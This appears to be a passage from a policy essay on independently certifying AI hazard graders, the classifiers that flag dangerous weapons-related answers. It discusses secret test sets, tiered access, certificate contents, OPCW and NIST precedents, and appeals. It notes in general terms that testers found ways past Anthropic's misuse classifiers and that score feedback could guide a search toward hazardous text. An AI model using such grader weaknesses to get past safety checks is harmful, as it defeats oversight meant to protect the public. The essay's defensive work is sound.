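New items are still the best protection against a leaked answer key. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. They also describe tests that generate new questions from templates. This would be an easy way to replace harmless items, but questions from the same template are not independent, so they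 provide less evidence than new scenarios.

### Why the grader itself is sensitive

An accurate grader is a hazard even if no test item leaks, because unrestricted re-grading would let an attacker replace trial and error in a laboratory with trial and error on a computer.

The best-known precedent comes from drug discovery. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that software designed to help chemists avoid toxic molecules could also guide a search towards them. The exercise was computational, and nobody made the molecules or confirmed the predictions. But it showed that a tool built to recognise hazards can be used to find them without adding any information to it.

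The danger depends on how much feedback the grader gives. A flag reveals at most 1 bit about a draft, while a score from 0 to 100 can reveal almost 7 and shows whether a small change helped. Bricman considers a similar risk for hashmarks, that someone might use the answer key to train a model on hazardous questions. He thinks the protocol limits this risk because an answer is either completely right or completely wrong and each check is slow. A typical hazard grader lacks both protections, since it gives partial credit and returns it within seconds.

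The grader's mistakes limit this risk. A search guided by scores exploits those mistakes too, so many of the highest-scoring drafts would not work. The risk therefore rises with the grader's accuracy, and attackers could use a certificate to identify a grader worth stealing.

Some fairly simple precautions can limit what a grader gives away. A live filter can block a message without revealing a score. A developer can show detailed scores to only a few staff, log every use, limit how many similar texts one person can grade, and protect the grader's weights and rubric like other dangerous material. These precautions don't work for a grader that anyone can download.

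DNA synthesis companies have a similar problem, because checking their orders requires a database of dangerous sequences. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a free system called SecureDNA compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database. This protects customers' designs and prevents anyone from mining the database for a "roadmap of dangerous sequences".

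### Tiered access in practice

A certifier can give different people different amounts of material instead of publishing it all or locking it all away. The clearest example is the handling of a 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others, which found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA-synthesis screening software missed them. Publishing the details immediately would have shown attackers how to get past the software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, the team worked confidentially with its partners for ten months and delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted improved software.

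Even then, the team did not publish everything. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full transparency to make the work reproducible, while others wanted restraint. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, manages access to the material, which is divided into tiers ranging from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

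Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material as the risk falls, and a trusted successor would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the programme permanently. A certifier would need similar provisions, because a sealed test set may still be dangerous after the organisation holding it has closed.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the same arrangement in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They tested four suppliers' screening tools on fragments of redesigned sequences and published each tool's overall performance, but the files containing the fragments and the tools' results for them are available only through IBBIS. The published performance figures correspond roughly to a grader's overall score, and the restricted files to its labelled test items.

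The published results identify the tools only by labels such as "Provider 1, Tool A", so neither an attacker looking for the weakest tool nor a DNA company looking for the strongest can tell which it is. Performance can differ widely between tools. For one fragment length, it ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A certifier could not withhold names in this way, because a certificate is useless unless it names the grader.

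These two papers show that tiered access can satisfy a leading journal, but they don't yet show how well it works. Microsoft's account doesn't give the number of researchers who have applied or been refused. IBBIS also took part in the follow-up study, so a sceptic who wants the data has to apply to an organisation involved in the research. For a grader, a body with no stake in the result should decide who gets access to the data.

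Tiered access could cover the grader as well as the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme to set access to each biological AI tool according to the risk it poses. Under such a scheme, an outside researcher might be allowed to submit a hundred texts to a hazard grader and see only its flags.

The Frontier Model Forum's three-tier guidance gives less detail about procedure but covers more kinds of information. Its "trusted networks" include government agencies, researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. It recommends disclosing specific model vulnerabilities only in private until the developer has fixed them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

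The guidance also lets the tier depend on the result. A finding that would normally be public can become private if it reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit. This makes sense for a single study, but if a certifier running a regular programme published good category scores and withheld bad ones, readers would soon learn that a missing score meant a bad one. Delaying all category scores by the same 12 months, whatever they show, would be safer.

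Truong and colleagues propose a simpler division between public design and private content. They would publish what a test measures and the evidence that it does so, but hide the questions, labels and scoring thresholds. Most of this suits a hazard grader, but the pass mark has to be public. Otherwise, nobody could tell what a certificate means, and the certifier could change the pass mark without anyone noticing.

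The table applies these ideas to four audiences. The "second institute" is another testing body that wants to check the certifier's calculations. It needs only the labels and verdicts to do this. The developer doesn't receive the labels and verdicts, because it might have seen some of the texts elsewhere. Cleared experts need texts to check the labels, but a random sample is enough, and they can read it at the holder's site.

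| Material | Public | Developer | Second institute | Cleared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test design, pass mark and panel's qualifications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall result | Pass or fail against the published limits | The same | Exact counts | Exact counts |
| Results by category | After a fixed delay | Pass or fail for each category | Exact counts | Exact counts |
| Panel's rubric | Outline | Outline, with harmless examples | Full version, under an agreement | Full version |
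| Labels and verdicts for each item | No | No | Yes, without the texts | For the sampled items |
| Experts' reasons | No | General description of any fault | No | For the sampled items, after labelling them independently |
| Full text of items | A few harmless examples | The same examples | No | Random sample, on site |
| Use of the grader | Only through the developer's products, without scores | Full, with logging | A limited number of runs | A limited number of runs |

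## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing a certificate

Most people who rely on a certificate will never see the test behind it, so the certificate has to state clearly what the certifier tested and when the result stops applying.

### A model certificate

This certificate is for grader G, the invented system that marks answers out of 10 and flags those scoring 7 or more. All figures are illustrative.

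| Line | Entry | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | G, version 4.1, with one hash of its weights, prompt, rubric, settings and code | Whether the grader in use is the one the certifier tested |
| Permitted use | Marking written answers in tests before a model's release, with a threshold of 7 | Nothing about live conversations or other thresholds |
| Hazard domain | Troubleshooting questions in biological field F, in English | Nothing about chemical, radiological or nuclear questions, or other languages |
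| Source of answers | Six named models released between March and October 2026 | Whether a newer model's answers are likely to resemble the tested ones |
| Test set | Commitment *C*, dated 2 November 2026, covering 400 hazardous and 400 harmless answers from separate scenarios | The holder fixed the items and labels before the test |
| Sensitivity | At least 95%, with 95% confidence; refusals count as misses | G probably misses no more than one in 20 hazardous answers of this kind |
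| Specificity | At least 95%, with 95% confidence | G probably flags no more than one in 20 harmless answers of this kind |
| Panel reliability | 0.93 for the average of three experts | The experts agreed closely, though they could share a mistake |
| Calibration against human trials | None | Nothing about whether people who receive highly graded answers succeed more often |
| Attempts | Passed on the first attempt | The pass did not come from repeated tries |
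| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027, unless the public register shows a suspension | When to stop relying on the certificate |

The certificate states sensitivity and specificity as limits, and the exact counts belong in a restricted annex so that developers can't tune to them. Suppose G missed 10 of the 400 hazardous answers and flagged 8 of the 400 harmless ones. Its sensitivity would be 97.5% (95% interval 95.5% to 98.8%) and its specificity 98.0% (96.1% to 99.1%). The published limits would still hold with up to 12 errors of each kind. The certifier can publish the exact figures once it retires the test set.

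Writing "none" for calibration is better than omitting the line, because many readers would otherwise assume that a certified grader predicts real harm. If the grader has been checked against stored transcripts from an uplift trial, the line could report that check and the age of the AI models in the trial.

The certificate also doesn't cover the models that G marks. A developer could truthfully advertise that it tested a model with a certified grader even if the grader flagged half of the model's answers.

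### How the OPCW tests laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, relies on outside laboratories to analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks. To qualify for this work, a laboratory has to hold accreditation and keep passing the organisation's proficiency tests, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

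In each test, one laboratory adds chemicals to samples and another evaluates the participants' reports. Each participant receives six samples, including blanks and controls, and has 15 days to analyse them and report (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024, *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*).

| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| A | The laboratory identifies every added chemical and supplies enough data to prove it |
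| B | It identifies all but one |
| C | It identifies more than half |
| D | It identifies less than half |
| F | It reports a chemical that isn't there, or misses the deadline |

To qualify to analyse environmental samples, a laboratory must score at least two A's and a B in its last three tests, so it can miss only one chemical across all three. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories, four of them temporarily suspended, in 24 countries.

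For biomedical samples, such as blood, OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) prescribes suspension for poor performance and loss of designation for more serious failures. A laboratory faces suspension after a single C or D, two B's in a row, or a late report. It loses its designation if it reports a chemical that isn't there, colludes with others or falsifies results. Skipping a year's test, losing accreditation or wrongly analysing the control samples that accompany real ones also leads to loss of designation. A suspended laboratory can't analyse real samples until it meets the standard again.

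Laboratories need proof as well as correct answers to score well in the tests. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants in the latest environmental test earned an A and eight earned a B. Seven of the eight with a B had named all seven chemicals but had not supplied enough data for one of them. Hungary's laboratory also named all seven, but it got a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. A certifier could adopt this principle by having specialists read the grader's written reasons for a sample of its correct flags. If G flagged a dangerous answer only because it contained the word "pathogen", the specialists would fail the reason even though the flag was correct.

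However, a test with so few chemicals gives only a rough measure of a laboratory's accuracy. OPCW (2025) describes an earlier round in which 23 regular participants submitted reports on time. Seven earned an A, and the other 16 all missed the same chemical. Even a laboratory that found all of about 22 chemicals in three tests could have a true miss rate of 13%. The OPCW partly compensates by testing every year and sending real samples to more than one laboratory. A certifier doesn't need to accept such a loose limit, because an automated grader can mark hundreds of items in a day.

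The OPCW also introduces new tests slowly. It has held seven exercises and two trial rounds on biological toxins since 2016, and OPCW (2026) describes the second trial as a step towards an official test. A certifier hoping to offer certificates for hazard graders within a year would have to shorten this process greatly.

The main weakness of the comparison is that a chemical sample has a known composition. Koester, Alfaro and colleagues (2026), in *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, describe a test in which their laboratory initially identified the wrong chemical from a standard database. They made a pure sample of that chemical and it did not match, but a pure sample of another candidate did, which showed that the database entry was wrong. No reference substance exists for "would help a novice build a weapon". A laboratory experiment can show that a procedure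 fails, but the seriousness of the hazard remains a judgement.

The OPCW can also publish the names of the added chemicals after each test, whereas a certifier has to keep its test items secret. The OPCW punishes a false positive far more severely than a miss, because a false positive could support a false accusation against a country. For a grader that marks a model's answers before release, the certifier's rules should punish a miss far more severely than a false positive.

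### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST has long tested face-recognition software on data that the developers have not seen, which it calls sequestered data. It runs the tests itself, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). A developer sends finished software, and NIST first checks that it gives the same output on NIST's machines as on the developer's. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

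Developers can submit software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune it to the test data. The testing continues under NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), which uses the same interval for most tests.

The closest precedent for a hazard grader is *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016), a plan to test face recognition on images of child sexual abuse that police had seized. The test was meant to help identify victims and suspects. Developers can't legally possess such images in most countries. Only NIST employees would run the software, and only on NIST machines. Developers could submit up to six versions for the main matching task over three phases, and NIST would send each developer a report after the first two. Because the task was new and difficult, NIST would let developers ask to have their names left out of the published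 results for those two phases.

Grother and Ngan also expected some wrong labels, such as one person appearing under two identities. They planned to check unusual scores to find these, but warned that some would remain. Wrong labels add about the same amount to every developer's error rate, so the ranking can still be sound. But they distort estimates of absolute performance, and can account for most of the measured errors of very accurate software.

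Labelling errors are a serious problem for a certificate with a fixed error limit. If 8 of the 400 answers labelled hazardous are really harmless, a perfect grader would appear to miss all eight, which would use up two-thirds of the 12 errors the certifier allows.

NIST reports error rates for different groups of people as well as overall. In one study, it tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. NIST leaves customers to decide whether a product is accurate enough for their purpose, while a certifier has to decide this in advance.

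The comparison with face recognition fails in two ways. Whether two photographs show the same person is a fact, even if someone has recorded it wrongly. A developer can also hand over a face-recognition algorithm as self-contained software, while many hazard graders depend on another company's large commercial model.

### Who could certify a grader

No organisation appears to certify hazard graders as of December 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the closest equivalent, in which the US and UK government institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block misuse. The institutes had direct access to the classifiers' scores. They found several ways to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic used these findings to improve them. This kind of testing finds weaknesses but doesn't measure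 how often a classifier misses hazardous text. Anthropic's account gives no error rates and mentions no certificate.

| Candidate | Classified expertise | Independence from developers | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Can work with other federal agencies, including those responsible for nuclear weapons | Government-funded, but under growing White House influence | Depends on voluntary cooperation |
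| UK AI Security Institute | Has staff from intelligence agencies and works with national security bodies | Government-funded, but helps companies improve their safeguards | None as a regulator |
| EU AI Office | Depends on member states | Part of the European Commission | Can investigate general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine their developers |
| AVERI | No known access | Nonprofit, with some money from employees of AI companies | None |

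The US centre has the best potential access to nuclear expertise but is in a weak position. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government's new voluntary framework as a way to test models' hacking abilities, so the framework is mainly relevant to a different risk.

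The UK institute is currently the strongest candidate. It has about 100 employees, including former weapons inspectors, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. But the institute can't compel a developer to submit a grader, and it keeps much of its research private. It has also helped Anthropic strengthen its classifiers, so a separate team would have to certify those classifiers.

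The EU AI Office could use the Commission's powers under the AI Act to ask how a developer validated its grader. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, appoint outside experts and fine their developers. However, the Act doesn't create a certificate for graders, and member states control most of the classified knowledge the office would need.

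AVERI, which took part in the secure-enclave pilot with Google DeepMind, is mainly working out how auditing should be done. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that wants to make outside audits effective and universal. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. AVERI would need to disclose these donations if it certified those companies' graders, but the donors may want stricter oversight of their employers.

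A certificate could draw on the four levels of assurance proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which range from audits over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A single test of grader G would provide assurance near the bottom of that scale. Regular checks while the grader is in use would raise the level.

A network could combine these strengths. Weapons agencies would write and hold the most sensitive items, the UK institute would run the test, AVERI or a similar body would check the design and calculations, and the EU could ask developers for the resulting certificate. The OPCW already divides its tests this way, with different laboratories preparing the samples and evaluating the results. But more people would handle hazardous material, and secrecy laws would limit what members could share. The first network would probably have to be small, perhaps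 one British and one American body for nuclear items, since the two countries already exchange classified nuclear information under a 1958 agreement.

The tests also need a source of funding that doesn't let developers choose the most lenient certifier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors with government oversight may be better than an agency that does everything itself. This arrangement would suit biology better than nuclear weapons, because many biology experts work outside government.

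### Expiry and re-testing

The OPCW tests its laboratories at least once a year. Six months is a more sensible limit for a hazard grader's certificate because AI companies release new models so often, although any fixed period is somewhat arbitrary. Some events should also trigger a new test before the certificate expires.

| Trigger | Immediate response | What restores the certificate |
|---|---|---|
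| The developer changes the grader | The certificate does not cover the new version | A test of the new version on freshly drawn items |
| A new model produces the answers | The certifier marks results for that model as provisional | An expert check of a sample of its answers |
| Specialists learn of a new threat | The certifier reviews the affected category | New labels and items, then a new test |
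| Someone may have leaked the items | The certifier suspends every certificate based on them | A test on a new set |

For a new model, the certifier could collect 60 answers that experts judge hazardous and suspend the certificate if the grader misses seven or more. A grader with a true miss rate of 5% would fail this check only about 3% of the time. If the new model's style had raised the miss rate to 15%, the grader would fail about four times in five. A well-protected model might refuse too often to supply 60 hazardous answers. The certifier would then need a version without safeguards, of the kind Anthropic has already provided to government testers.

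New threat knowledge is harder to handle openly. Suppose specialists discover that a step everyone considered harmless solves an important problem for an attacker. Some labels in the test set are now wrong, and a grader that matches them will repeat the mistake. But suddenly suspending every certificate in one narrow field would show attackers where to look. The certifier could reduce this risk by revising all categories on fixed dates and not explaining individual changes, although an urgent threat might require action before the next date.

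Test items may have leaked if a grader performs much better on old items than on new ones, or if it matches labels that the certifier assigned by coin toss. The certifier should suspend the certificate while it investigates, without implying that the developer cheated, because an expert or contractor may have leaked the items.

As in the OPCW's rules, suspension and withdrawal should have different causes. A certifier should suspend a certificate if the grader fails a routine check, and withdraw it if the developer secretly replaces the certified grader or falsifies its records. During a suspension, the developer could keep using the grader for research but would need experts to mark the answers that affect a release decision. The OPCW also requires a laboratory that makes an error to report the cause and the remedy before it can enter another test. A certifier should require the same of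 a developer whose grader fails.

A grader's good performance in use could reduce the testing needed to renew its certificate. Under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), satisfactory work on real samples can count as an A in the next test, as long as the laboratory also identifies the chemicals in its control samples. A certifier could similarly count expert checks of a grader's recent work towards renewal, but it would still need hidden items with known labels to measure the grader's misses.

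### Appealing without seeing the items

After an OPCW test, participants discuss the preliminary results at a meeting and have two weeks to comment and say whether they accept their rating. A developer should have the same opportunity, but it can't challenge labels on items it isn't allowed to read.

Some appeals don't require access to the items. The developer can compare the hash of the tested grader with its own records and check how the scoring program counted refusals. For disputes about labels, a cleared representative could read the items on the developer's behalf. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a "special advocate" sees secret evidence that is withheld from the person affected. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

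The appeal could work as follows:

1. The representative reads the answers on which the grader and the panel disagreed, along with the grader's written reasons, and selects the labels to challenge.
2. The certifier mixes the challenged answers with randomly chosen ones from the rest of the test set.
3. Experts who had no part in the original test label them all, without seeing the earlier labels or the grader's verdicts.
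4. The certifier recalculates the result and tells the developer only whether it has changed, with a general description of any fault in the test.

Suppose G missed 15 of the 400 hazardous answers, three more than the certifier allows. If the new experts decided that four of the 15 were harmless and confirmed the labels on the randomly chosen answers, G would have 11 misses out of 396 and would pass. If they also rejected many of the labels on the randomly chosen answers, the test set would be in doubt, and the certifier would have to label it again before any grader could pass or fail.

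The representative must not work on hazard graders for some time afterwards. The certifier should limit the number of appeals, since even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the labels.

A second institute could use its own rubric to re-label a random sample of the test set, without waiting for an appeal. If its experts disagreed with six of 100 labels, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 2% and 13%. That is too high to ignore when the certifier promises error rates below 5%. The institute should therefore recalculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity with its own labels. If the grader passes with only one of the two sets of labels, the certifier should disclose this on the certificate.

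### Why anyone should trust a secret test

One objection to a secret test is that it replaces trust in the developer with trust in the certifier. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people must not accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same criticism could apply to a certificate based on secret items.

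The White House finalised its AI testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some critics of the changes at CAISSI fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. Security is a good reason to hide hazardous test items, but not to hide the test design, the pass mark or the number of graders that failed.

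One reply is that people already rely on institutions that keep secrets. The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories analyse which real samples, but it publishes each laboratory's name and rating. It has designated laboratories in China, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have strong reasons to expose one another's mistakes. A few friendly institutes that depend on the same AI companies for access would provide a weaker check.

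Another reply is that dated commitments, public logs of each attempt and a second institute's checks reduce how much anyone has to take on trust. A bad result would then stay hidden only if several organisations cooperated to hide it or made the same mistake.

These replies address dishonesty better than honest error. Users of a face-recognition system will eventually notice if it performs badly, but a hazard grader's misses may leave no visible trace, so a flawed certificate could go unchallenged for years. A second panel with different training and a different rubric is therefore more valuable than another proof that the software ran correctly. Without such a panel, the public would have little evidence that the test's labels were right.
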